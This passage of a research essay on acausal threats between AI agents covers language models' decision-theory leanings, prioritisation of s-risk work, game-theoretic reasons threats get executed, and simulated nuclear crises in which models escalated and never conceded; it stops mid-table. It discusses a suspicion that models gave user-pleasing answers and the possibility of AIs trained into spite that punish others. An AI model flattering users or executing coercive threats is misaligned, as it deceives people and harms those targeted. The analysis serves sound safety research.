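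The trend seems to have continued. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic also found more capable models to be more favourable to evidential decision theory when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Models now also understand the theories very well. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 was right on 98% of the questions that have a correct answer, although this doesn't tell us which theory it would follow.

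Kundu and colleagues studied choices instead of opinions by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar its opponent was to itself, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven of ten trials, and not at all at 100%. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players, which is a little discouraging for norms that many civilisations would have to share. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so those models were not judging for themselves whether the connection was real.

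Training can change these attitudes. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each, and two defectors got nothing. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The training rewarded each answer for beating the average of its group. If 90% of the copies cooperated, a cooperator could expect 0.8 points and a defector 1.8, so the training reinforced defection even though all the copies would have done better if they had all cooperated. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as correct. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and two moved the other way. The setup was deliberately simple, and the size of the effect in commercial training is unknown.

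Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as correct 100 times out of 100. A commenter suspected that the models were giving the answer users probably wanted, since people who bring up such a niche theory usually favour it. The question didn't name any theory, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The tests also provide little evidence about the distinction that matters most for threats. An evidential agent pays the mechanical blackmailer and a functional agent refuses, but the two agree on many questions about copies and predictors. In a forum comment, Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential decision theory. Functional and evidential decision theory gave the same answer on 13 of them, and only two of the 17 clearly separated evidential decision theory from its updateless version. A member of the benchmark's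 team has said they would like to add updatelessness as a separate dimension.

A superintelligent agent might have quite different attitudes from today's models, either because of its training or because it had thought about the matter for longer. Even if the present trend away from causal decision theory continued, executed threats would not necessarily become less likely. A causal agent neither concedes to acausal threats nor carries them out, so models that move away from causal decision theory come closer to being agents that could do both.

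## The case for working on other problems first

People who accept that distant agents might threaten one another, and that some would follow through, still have to decide how much effort the problem deserves. Few people are available to work on s-risks from AI. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a forum post that calls for more of this work, estimates that about a tenth as many people work on these risks as on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what humans intend. If those few people work on acausal threats, they have less time for dangers that are nearer and easier to study.

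### Ordinary conflict between AIs

One commenter on the post ranked acausal blackmail first among s-risks, giving the example of an AI in another universe that blackmails our AI into torturing everyone. Another thought this sounded "lunatic". The post's author considered acausal cooperation very important in other respects, but struggled to see how it could influence anyone's thinking about s-risks. The author preferred to think about causal conflict, which has happened countless times in history and needs only to be applied to AIs.

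In the commenter's example, our AI tortures people because it gives in to a threat, not because anyone executes one. A policy of refusing would prevent that torture but might lead to an executed threat instead.

The author also prefers to work on causal conflict because its remedies would benefit AIs whatever their goals. Two people who can't trust each other may fight when they could have traded. Escrow lets them trade by having a third party hold the goods until both sides have delivered. The author expects every reasonably rational AI to adopt a similar invention voluntarily, whereas alignment means imposing values that most possible AIs would not share.

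A reader objected that if such a solution would benefit every AI, the AIs would find it without our help. Another reader, who also gives high priority to AI conflict, agreed but considered the work worthwhile because some rational AIs would not avoid conflict by default, and developers could steer towards those that would avoid it. The author added that there may be several good but incompatible ways to bargain, each favouring a different side, so the agents would first have to agree on which to use. Humans might help by putting an obvious candidate into the training data early.

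Escrow is useless to agents who have no contact, because no third party can reach both of them. But remedies for ordinary conflict that change the agent itself, for example by making it less vengeful, would still work. Most of the Center on Long-Term Risk's current work, on how agents bargain and what character traits models acquire in training, is at least partly of this kind. This seems a good argument for studying ordinary conflict first, though it doesn't cover problems that arise only without contact, such as guessing what a distant agent demands.

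### Alignment first

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared s-risks with alignment in an earlier forum discussion. He was replying to someone who thought an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than a catastrophe such as human extinction, without being a million times less likely. Christiano agreed that anyone who accepted that ratio should worry mainly about s-risks. He guessed that they were about 100 times less likely, and that the available ways to reduce them were perhaps ten times less effective. On those numbers, an s-risk would have to be 1,000 times worse than extinction to deserve equal effort.

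He doubted that it was a million times worse, because extinction might also prevent an enormous amount of happiness. He put the chance that good experiences can be produced as efficiently as bad ones at more than 25%. Suppose there is exactly a 25% chance that extinction is as bad as the s-risk, and that otherwise the s-risk is a million times worse. If we hold the badness of the s-risk fixed, it is about four times as bad as extinction is on average. If we hold the badness of extinction fixed instead, the s-risk is on average about 750,000 times as bad. Which problem comes first therefore depends on the choice of scale, and the probabilities alone don't determine which scale to use.

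People with suffering-focused views may reject the comparison anyway. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* gives a personal exchange rate of about ten years of extreme bliss for one second of extreme suffering, or roughly 300 million to one, but notes that this number varies a lot with the scenario.

Christiano also argued that the best direct intervention he could think of, making our civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, was much less urgent than alignment. His reason was presumably that people with an aligned AI could work on extortion later, whereas people who had lost control of their AI could not go back and align it. He made an exception for the possibility that, if alignment fails, we may end up committed to a particular, and probably mistaken, view of decision theory. He still thought that research to understand s-risks better deserved some resources, even from people who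 don't give suffering special priority.

DiGiovanni replies to the general case for alignment by arguing that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. It isn't sufficient because humans might use an obedient AI to do terrible things. A malevolent ruler could control it, and even ordinary people might spread sentient life through space without preventing much of its suffering. Partial success could be dangerous too. An AI that almost shares our values takes suffering into account, so a small mistake might lead it to create suffering instead of preventing it. In a harmless case of this at OpenAI, a bug caused a language model to maximise the outputs that people had rated worst. Alignment may not be necessary because rough control over an AI's preferences and how it makes decisions may be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

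Sotala and Gloor are more optimistic about alignment. Most humans don't want astronomical suffering, so an AI that shares their values should try to prevent it. DiGiovanni's objections show that this could go wrong, but not that it usually would.

Alignment could both reduce and increase the risk of executed threats. An AI with humane values would probably be reluctant to torture simulated beings to punish a distant agent, so alignment should reduce the number of threateners in our region. But it would also make our AI a better target for distant threateners, whose values our alignment work would not change.

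### By-products and cruelty

Other sources of suffering require fewer things to go wrong. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might build worker robots or software agents that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to guide behaviour. The AI would only have to be indifferent to their suffering, and it wouldn't need a rival to threaten. Even an AI trying to maximise happiness might do this. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. An AI that took this number literally might send out robots that suffer rather than spend time designing ones that don't.

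Large-scale cruelty could also happen without a bargaining failure. People might fill enormous computer games with characters who can suffer, or an AI might be instructed to give every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions. Sotala and Gloor think it practically certain that some of these people would use their territory for large-scale cruelty. A participant in a forum discussion about s-risks thought that sadists would probably torture uploaded human minds, and that this could be many times worse than factory farming because computers can simulate many victims at once and very quickly.

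DiGiovanni notes that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur together, so people who want to cause suffering may also be unusually good at manipulating others and unusually eager for power. Many people without these traits believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them, and a dictator might act on that belief indefinitely. It may be easier to keep malevolent people out of power than to influence AIs predictably, since people are easier to model. Researchers can also learn from slavery, factory farming and cruel dictatorships, while nobody has observed an acausal threat.

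The reply is that suffering chosen to coerce someone may be much worse than suffering that arises as a by-product. Christiano thought that even someone who cared only about suffering should care only about suffering that an agent had optimised, and that conflict was one of the few scenarios under discussion that could plausibly produce it. This is a reason not to rank dangers by how often they would occur. The reply is weaker when threats are compared with cruelty, because a sadist also tries to make suffering intense.

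Sotala and Gloor point out that if only minds with a particular kind of self-model can suffer, an indifferent AI is less likely to create such minds by accident. A threatener would create them on purpose, so the harder it is to produce suffering accidentally, the larger the share of it that deliberate harm is likely to cause. But people alive today can still do more about robots and rulers in their own part of the universe than about an agent they will never meet.

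### Whether anyone can tell what helps

A more radical objection, made partly by people who have worked on s-risks, is that we don't know which actions would reduce them. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Sylvester Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who judges actions by all their consequences should often admit to having no idea which is best. Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé wrote the paper at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kollin also did part of the work. Clifton had earlier suggested that threats might be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

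The paper's example is a choice between two donations. One pays for nets that protect a child from malaria, and the other grants a wish to a sick child. Saving lives may increase the population, which could make the world richer or exhaust its resources, so the choice also affects future generations.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child who wants a wish | Future if resources run out | Future if they last |
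|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose the probability that resources run out is 30% after the wish, but we can say only that it is between 30% and 80% after the nets. The wish has an expected value of 6. The nets have an expected value of 15 at 30% and −60 at 80%, and are better only if the probability is below 36%. We have no evidence that favors one number within the range. On the view that Kollin and colleagues defend, one option is better than another only if it is at least as good for every probability in the range and strictly better for at least one, so neither donation is better than the other.

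Threats could produce the same difficulty. Training an AI to refuse them helps if threateners predict the refusal well, but may lead to more executed threats if they predict it badly. Someone who can't narrow down how accurate the predictions are can't say whether the training would reduce expected suffering. When the agents have no contact, the range of plausible accuracy is probably even wider, and nobody will ever observe the result.

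Kollin and colleagues propose that we set aside, or "bracket", the consequences we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In the example, that means ignoring future generations and buying the nets. (With the published numbers, the nets are never better than the wish for future generations, so we would be clueless about those generations only if the range started slightly below 30%.) One version sets aside each beneficiary for whom the better option is unclear. Kollin and colleagues prefer a version in which we look for the largest groups for which the better option is clear. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) takes up the version that works beneficiary by beneficiary.

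Either version tends to favour helping people soon over trying to influence the far future. The beneficiaries can also be regions of space and time instead of people. A distant region where Alice might punish refusal would then be an obvious one to set aside.

One reply is that some actions have lasting effects that we can predict. In the earlier guide, DiGiovanni suggested looking for conditions that, once established, would persist for a very long time, such as rule by an AI with fixed goals. We would then only need to predict which actions make better conditions of this kind more likely in the near future. The later paper, which DiGiovanni co-wrote, argues that even these attempts can backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, for instance, and warnings about catastrophes might show malicious people what they could do.

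The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill don't think our uncertainty is this severe. They think every probability in a reasonable range implies that work to reduce AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, because we are unaware of many of the ways our actions could affect the future.

A commenter on the bracketing proposal pointed out that many people who work on AI safety think AI could soon kill people who are alive now, including those who receive malaria nets. We can't set those people aside as unknowable future beneficiaries. The commenter did, however, accept bracketing as an argument against acting on acausal trade. So although cluelessness threatens all long-term work, it seems to count more against work on acausal threats than against alignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk has continued its work, but says it wants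 interventions that look beneficial even after accounting for deep uncertainty.

### Whether hating suffering attracts threats

Christiano also asked whether civilisations that hate suffering increase s-risk or reduce it. They give threateners a reason to create suffering, but they may also use their influence to prevent it, especially through acausal trade. If they reduce s-risk overall, people who want to prevent suffering have another reason to want humanity to survive. If they increase s-risk, someone who cared only about suffering might do harm even by helping such a civilisation gain resources.

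Christiano guessed that mature civilisations reduce s-risk, because immature ones probably provide much of the incentive for threats while having almost no influence, whereas sensible, mature ones would add little. But later in the same discussion he wrote that "almost all s-risks occur precisely because of civilizations that hate suffering". The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless most of the danger comes from civilisations that have not yet learned to deal with extortion.

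Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, found it just as plausible that such civilisations reduce suffering. Dai thought we would probably get the answer wrong if we tried to settle it now, but that a well-designed AI could study the question at leisure and, if necessary, decide not to turn us into a civilisation that hates suffering. Christiano replied that waiting made sense for someone with moderate moral uncertainty, but not for someone already committed to a suffering-focused view. Lukas Gloor added that waiting might fail if an AI's initial assumptions or decision theory were important and hard to get exactly right, though he thought flawed designs might correct themselves.

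The danger of attracting threats seems greater when agents can meet. A neighbouring Alice can find out that Bob hates suffering and threaten to cause it. Sotala and Gloor warn developers about this when they discuss fallback goals, which are simple goals an AI would adopt if its main goals failed a safety test. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, and there were several superintelligences, the others could create suffering to coerce the AI. A distant Alice responds to how common she thinks agents like Bob are. One more of them would hardly change her estimate unless she could model him individually.

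Parties who never make contact could still trade to reduce suffering, but such trade is difficult to distinguish from giving in to a threat. Suppose Alice would run her factories with minds that suffer because they use slightly fewer resources. Bob could make crystal for her in exchange for her using minds that don't suffer, and both would gain. But if Alice would have created no suffering without the prospect of Bob's crystal, the same offer would be a concession to a threat. Bob can only infer which Alice he is dealing with, so a policy of making such offers might reward some threateners too. This supports Christiano's suggestion that people who want to prevent s-risks might do somewhat better to spread a strong commitment to resisting extortion than to spread concern for suffering.

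### Questions that may not wait

Christiano's argument about timing assumes that a later, wiser civilisation could still deal with extortion. In 2024 Chi Nguyen, a researcher who takes acausal interactions seriously, argued that some of these questions need attention before or while people develop advanced AI.

One of Nguyen's reasons is that learning too much can destroy the chance to cooperate. Suppose Alice and Bob might each lose all their money, and they agree beforehand that if one of them does, the other will share. Both gain from this insurance. But if Alice can find out in advance whether she will lose her money, she will agree only if she learns that she will lose it. Once Bob knows she has looked, he should refuse any deal she offers.

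In ordinary life, Alice might look secretly and lose nothing. Nguyen thinks such cheating would be very difficult in acausal cooperation, where Bob acts on a model of what Alice does. People with access to a superhuman AI might therefore ask it so many questions that they ruin their chances of cooperating and perhaps end up in acausal conflict. They couldn't repair the damage later by thinking harder, because they couldn't unlearn the answers.

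A reader found the argument too brief to explain why Nguyen was worried about this. Nguyen had said only that there were good reasons to expect cheating to be difficult, and that explaining them would take too long. The insurance example shows how knowledge can prevent a beneficial deal, but it doesn't show that a failed deal would lead anyone to execute a threat. Showing that would take a further argument, for example that one side would resort to coercion without the deal.

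Nguyen's other reason is that early choices may determine which decision theory an AI-assisted civilisation eventually accepts. If humans are going to lose control of AI, they can influence how it treats distant agents only before that happens. This extends the exception that Christiano had already made for failed alignment. The argument doesn't require anyone to know the right decision theory now. Nguyen calls the whole area extremely confusing and would rather improve AIs' ability to reason about it than push them towards particular views.

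In early 2024 Nguyen warned that language models were quite bad at decision theory and that lessons from them might not apply to later systems. The recent benchmark results show that models have since become very good at questions with known answers, so researchers can now test how they reason about the subject. It is still unclear whether training today's models would influence their much more capable successors.

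## How threats between capable agents could still end in execution

A threatener gains nothing by threatening a target that is certain to refuse, and it never has to carry out an ordinary threat against a target that is certain to concede. Executed threats come from the cases in between, where the threatener thinks the target may give in but the target refuses. Such cases could be common even among agents that reason well, because a threat can be worth making even when it will probably fail.

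### When a threat is worth making

Suppose Alice commits herself to a threat that she can't withdraw. Bob concedes with probability p, and she then gains G. If he refuses, she executes the threat, which costs her C. Her average result is

pG − (1 − p)C.

This is greater than zero when

p > C/(G + C).

If G is 10 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. At p = 0.2, Alice wins 10 a fifth of the time and loses 1 the rest of the time, so she gains 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 on average, even though 80% of her threats end in execution.

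| Chance that Bob concedes | Alice's average result if she threatens | Cases that end in execution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | None, because she makes no threat |
| 5% | −0.45 | None, because she makes no threat |
| 10% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 80% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 50% |
| 100% | 10 | None, because Bob always concedes |

In the earlier example of Alice's button, where she stood to gain $1,000 and execution cost $500, the threshold is one in three. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. No executions happen if targets always concede or if they concede less often than the threshold, and executions are most frequent when the concession rate is just above it. The less execution costs relative to the prize, the lower the threshold and the larger the share of threats that can fail without deterring Alice.

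A small change in how targets behave can therefore have a large effect. If the chance of concession rises from 5% to 10%, the share of cases that end in execution goes from zero to 90%. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Clifton similarly warns that making commitments more believable might encourage agents to commit to threats more often, and so increase the total damage from conflict.

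The same formula applies without contact, but p is then the share whose policy is to concede among all the agents Alice can't tell apart from Bob. Alice must also believe that her own policy makes a difference to that share, which she won't if she follows causal decision theory.

### Guessing how much the target will give up

Why would Alice ever demand something that Bob might refuse? In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon answered a similar question about states. War is costly, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon examined what could stop rational leaders from finding it.

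In Fearon's model, one state takes as much of a disputed territory as it likes, and the other either accepts this or goes to war. If the first state knows exactly how much the second will tolerate, it takes that much and there is no war. But if it doesn't know how costly the second state would find a war, taking more brings a larger gain if the second state accepts and a greater risk that it won't. Fearon proved that under very broad conditions the first state's best choice carries some risk of war, provided that its own costs of fighting are not too large.

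In Fearon's model, the state that receives the demand starts the fighting, whereas a threatener does the harm itself, but the trade-off is the same. Suppose half of all possible Bobs would give up as much as 10 to avoid what Alice threatens, and the other half only 2. Alice can't tell which kind she faces, and she loses 1 if she executes the threat. If she demands 2, every Bob gives in and she gains 2. If she demands 10, half of them give in and she gains 4.5 on average. She therefore demands 10 and executes half of her threats. Demanding 2 becomes the better choice only if she would lose more than 6 by executing. Neither side has made a mistake, yet in half the cases a demand just below 2 would have left both better off.

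Bob can't solve the problem by telling Alice what he would accept. Every Bob would like her to believe that he will pay only 2, so she learns nothing when he says it. In Fearon's example from July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this whether or not it was true. Three days before the warning, the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing, but they often work by creating a real danger of war.

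Advanced AIs might be better at proving what they would accept. Clifton suggests that two AIs could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other, then report only what the AIs needed to reach a bargain, keeping any military secrets hidden. But an AI in a race with rivals might not have time to make itself this transparent. Learning how willing a complex civilisation is to fight might also require computationally intensive simulations of it.

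Distant agents can't inspect each other's copies, send warnings or mobilise troops where the other can see them. Bob can't lie to Alice either, so the incentive to mislead, which is central to Fearon's explanation, takes a different form. Bob can appear stubborn to an accurate predictor only by being stubborn. If Alice's model of Bob is good enough to show whether he is stubborn, she can ask for the right amount and this cause of execution disappears. If she knows only that half of the agents like him would pay 10, she faces the same gamble as before. The second case seems more likely because distant agents have only general reasoning to go on, at least unless they are almost perfect predictors.

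### Committing before looking

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states may be unable to bind themselves to a bargain. A declining state may attack a rising one now because the rising state can't credibly promise not to take advantage of its strength later. AIs may find it easier to bind themselves. For example, two AIs could agree on a treaty and jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry it out. But this ability would also let an agent bind itself to a demand.

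DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs want the same resource, and each can build a successor that will insist on 60% of it. Each AI needs some time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before finding out that the other has done the same. Their demands would then add up to 120% of the resource.

An obvious remedy would be for each AI to demand 60% unless it sees that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni points out why the AIs might reject this. An AI that is known to back down when it meets a high demand gives others a reason to make high demands, so it may prefer a commitment with no exceptions. (Other remedies come up later.)

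Incompatible demands lead to an executed threat if at least one agent has also committed to punishing refusal. DiGiovanni describes two agents negotiating over which values to give a successor. One demands half the influence whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each policy might have worked well against a more flexible opponent, but because neither agent yields, the second sets off the device.

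Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why agents might hurry into such commitments. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats. In a game of Chicken between two such agents, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. Everyone would be better off if they all thought longer before committing, but each does better by committing before the others.

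Agents could also end up carrying out threats while trying to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies severely but define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

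For example, suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten units of a resource, and Bob has no use for more than four. Maximizing the product of their gains gives Alice six units and Bob four. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead divides the units in proportion to the most each could get, which is ten for Alice and four for Bob, so she gets about 7.1 and he gets about 2.9. If each has committed to the rule that suits them better, they will demand about 11.1 units in total, and each will see the other as a bully who deserves punishment.

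One objection is that a highly capable AI would foresee this danger. Kokotajlo replies that the race encourages agents to commit while they still know little, so they may commit before they are very capable. Another objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans. He answers that an AI can make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and that some AIs will be harder to retaliate against than people are. In 2019 he was not certain that commitment races were a big problem, but a year later he called them one of the most important things to think about. His argument shows that agents have an incentive to commit early, but not how strong it would be compared with their reasons to wait.

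Agents can race to commit first without any contact, because Kokotajlo says that "first" refers to what an agent has learned about the others when it commits, not to clock time. Throwing away a steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it, but a commitment can also work if the other agent predicts it. If Bob works out Alice's commitment before settling his own policy, she has in effect moved first, even if she lives billions of years later. Kokotajlo expects the problem to be worse in acausal bargaining, where many agents may be predicting each other's thoughts. Every further step of reasoning might show an agent that another has already committed, so agents are under constant pressure to stop thinking early.

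Distant agents have no shared resource to divide, but their commitments can still clash, as when Alice commits to punishing refusal and Bob commits to refusing. In DiGiovanni's example, the danger lasts only until the AIs can verify each other's commitments, which agents without contact can never do. Clifton also notes that even perfect credibility and openness would not remove this problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit while they are unsure what others will commit to. The lack of contact therefore weakens this explanation for conflict less than it weakens the one based on hidden information. Agents that foresaw this might renounce threats, but they would have to do so before the race to commit had begun.

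### Getting the other side wrong

So far Alice may have estimated every probability correctly and lost a gamble. She may also get the probabilities wrong. Suppose she thinks Bob will concede 30% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. If she gains 10 when he concedes and loses 1 when she carries out the threat, she expects to make 2.3 per threat. She actually loses 0.78 per threat on average, and 98% of her threats end in execution. She would have made no threats if she had known the true probability.

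Even if Alice misjudges targets in both directions, her threats will fail more often than she expects, because she threatens the targets she wrongly thinks are weak and leaves alone the ones she wrongly thinks are stubborn. Bob can make mistakes too, such as refusing a serious threat because he thinks it is a bluff.

Fearon leaves such errors out of his explanation, since fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. But he finds it entirely plausible that analysts will disagree about something very complicated. Much of game theory also assumes an equilibrium, in which every agent's strategy is the best response to what the others actually do. A 2026 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that this assumption has confused the study of bargaining, and that examining what agents believe about each other is better. If agents need not be in equilibrium,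 one agent's plan can depend on a false belief about the other.

If Alice were in contact with the agents she threatens, she would probably revise her estimate and stop after a few refusals. A distant Alice gets no such correction, so she may go on executing threats for as long as she has the resources.

A distant Alice may also execute her threat against a Bob who concedes, because she can only predict his choice. Suppose she is wrong one time in ten, whatever Bob does. If every Bob concedes, she still executes against 10% of them. If only a fifth concede, she executes against 74% of all Bobs, including some who conceded. So even universal concession would not end executions between distant agents, as it would between agents in contact.

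Poor predictions can do only limited harm, however. When Alice is right 90% of the time, Bob can reduce the chance of execution from 90% to 10% by conceding. When she is right 60% of the time, he can reduce it only from 60% to 40%. If she is merely guessing, he can't reduce it at all, so he has no reason to concede and Alice has no reason to threaten him. The most dangerous predictions are good enough to make concession look worthwhile but bad enough to be wrong fairly often. It is hard to say how many pairs of distant agents would be in that range, though early or hastily built AIs seem more likely to be in it than mature superintelligences.

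### Spite

An agent may also enjoy carrying out the threat. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), call an agent spiteful if, in at least some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. It might want to harm everyone, only members of some group, or only those it thinks have wronged it.

Spite can make an agent more willing to carry out a threat. If Alice's satisfaction at hurting Bob offsets half of what she loses by executing the threat, C falls from 1 to 0.5 and the threshold from about 9% to just under 5%. If it outweighs the whole loss, she is glad to execute whenever he refuses. But if she enjoys hurting Bob whether or not he refuses, she may harm him even after he concedes. He then gains nothing by conceding, and her behavior is cruelty rather than a threat. If Alice is vengeful instead, she wants to hurt only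 those who defy her, so Bob can still avoid the harm by giving in, and she no longer needs any device to make herself follow through.

Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an agent would lose nothing from conflict by its own standards. But milder forms of the preferences that would make this possible could still make the other causes of conflict worse. A somewhat spiteful agent will accept fewer settlements, and one that likes risk will gamble more readily on the other side giving in.

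Training could produce spiteful preferences in several ways. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest against its opponents, an agent can improve its chances by lowering the others' scores. An AI that learns from human examples may pick up the human desire for revenge. Spite can also benefit an agent because others give way when they expect it to fight no matter how much it would lose.

Macé and colleagues suggest that agents in training might learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal for ever. Since no agent betrays another, the punishment never happens during training, and the agents never learn that it is too harsh. It might first occur after deployment. They present such mechanisms as possibilities, and they are unsure how much AI developers' usual methods encourage spite.

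Spite matters particularly when the agents have no contact, because it could lead to acausal executions even if the threatener has no interest in acausal reasoning. A causal Alice would otherwise never carry out an acausal threat, but if she is vengeful and cares about what Bob wants, she may create the suffering because he would hate it. She may do so even if she expects to influence no one and Bob never finds out.

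Still, Alice would have to resent someone she has never met and whose refusal she has only inferred. People usually take revenge on those who have actually done something, and training would mostly reward an AI for harming opponents in the same environment. It is unclear whether this kind of grudge would extend to hypothetical strangers. Spite is also less useful for frightening distant agents, because they may know too little about Alice's character to respond to it.

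### Following through when nobody is watching

A distant Alice without spite would rather only pretend to execute, but that fails if Bob predicts her accurately. She can then gain from the threat only if she really would execute it against someone who refuses. If nobody refuses, she loses nothing by having this policy. But if the class of agents she is threatening includes some who refuse, she has to execute the threat against them. If she dropped the policy whenever following it would leave her worse off, she would have a different policy, and Bob would predict that one instead. Kokotajlo likewise says that bluffing is impossible in acausal bargaining.

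Alice doesn't have to execute every time. Suppose that Bob would lose 1 by conceding and regards the threatened harm as a loss of 100. He has a reason to concede if she executes against slightly more than 1% of those who refuse, and an accurate predictor would know that percentage. Her average loss per refusal then falls from 1 to about 0.01, and the share of targets who must concede for her to profit falls from 9% to about 0.1%. She can now profit from threatening a population in which almost everyone refuses, although each refusal is much less likely to end in execution. Without spite or some other motive, she would have no reason to execute more often.

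The argument is weaker if Bob can predict only what agents like Alice tend to do. Alice could then save her resources by not executing her threat, without much effect on his estimate. But if she thinks similar agents are making the same choice for the same reasons, she can't treat her decision as an exception. Her reasoning would lead them all to stop executing threats, and agents like Bob would stop conceding. So the agents with the most reason to execute threats unseen are those that predict each other well and regard their decisions as linked. Some optimists expect these same agents to settle on peaceful norms.

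### Language models in simulated conflicts

No experiment can reproduce a threat between civilisations that never meet, but researchers have tested language models in simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move, then announced an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had decided.

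Threats rarely worked. Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions, both threats and attacks, and found that the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them, and after only 18% of those at the level where tactical nuclear weapons come into use. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing badly. The few threats that succeeded came from players that had already shown they would follow through.

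The 25% rate measures de-escalation, and a model that switched from nuclear to conventional attacks counted as having de-escalated although it gave up nothing. The rate of real concessions was zero. A 25% concession rate would be well above the 9% threshold in the earlier illustration, so a threatener with those payoffs would keep making threats.

The models also made serious prediction errors in the games. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline, mostly by showing restraint while its opponents escalated, but won six of the eight with one. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear attack, which the simulation's rule for random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had based its prediction on a long record of its opponent's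 behaviour, which a distant agent would not have.

Credibility did not reliably prevent nuclear use. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The outcome seems to have depended more on what each side expected the other to do than on how firmly it expected it.

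The design probably encouraged escalation. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and the prompts gave the leaders traits such as a fear of looking weak or a high tolerance for risk. In some scenarios, the player was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the patterns firmly and that newer models may behave differently.

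A quite different experiment found almost no retaliation among language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares models with humans in a public goods game, where players choose how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone, then see the contributions and can pay to punish each other. Among humans, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, and punished free riders tended to strike back. Among the models, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero, from −0.13 to 0.12 depending on the model's size.

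A language model that escalates in a nuclear crisis is not necessarily vengeful in general. The models that did not retaliate may not be forgiving either, because they may have failed to connect one round with the next. The two experiments used different games and measured different things, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast is due to the models.

Both experiments are even weaker evidence about acausal threats. Payne's players came closest to the acausal case when they chose their moves simultaneously, since each had to act on a forecast. But they could see everything from earlier turns, announce their intentions and change course after a mistake. Neither experiment shows whether a model would use resources to punish someone it could never observe, or whether it would give in to such a threat. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) examines prediction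 between agents with no communication or other causal contact. Prediction needs its own tests because, as a forum comment on related experiments explains, a model may be inclined to coordinate with distant agents and still lack the possibly quite advanced abilities needed to do it with a model unlike itself. A threatener would need similar abilities to work out what a distant target fears and whether it would give in.

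## How much suffering executed threats could add

If capable agents sometimes carry out threats, the harm could be anything from trivial to overwhelming. Executed threats might be common but each cause little suffering, or a handful might cause most of the suffering in the future. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total, but we can set out what one would need.

### Six factors

The suffering from executed threats is the product of six factors:

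suffering = occasions × share threatened × share refused × share executed × resources per execution × suffering per unit of resources.

| Factor | Evidence when agents are in contact | Difference without contact |
|---|---|---|
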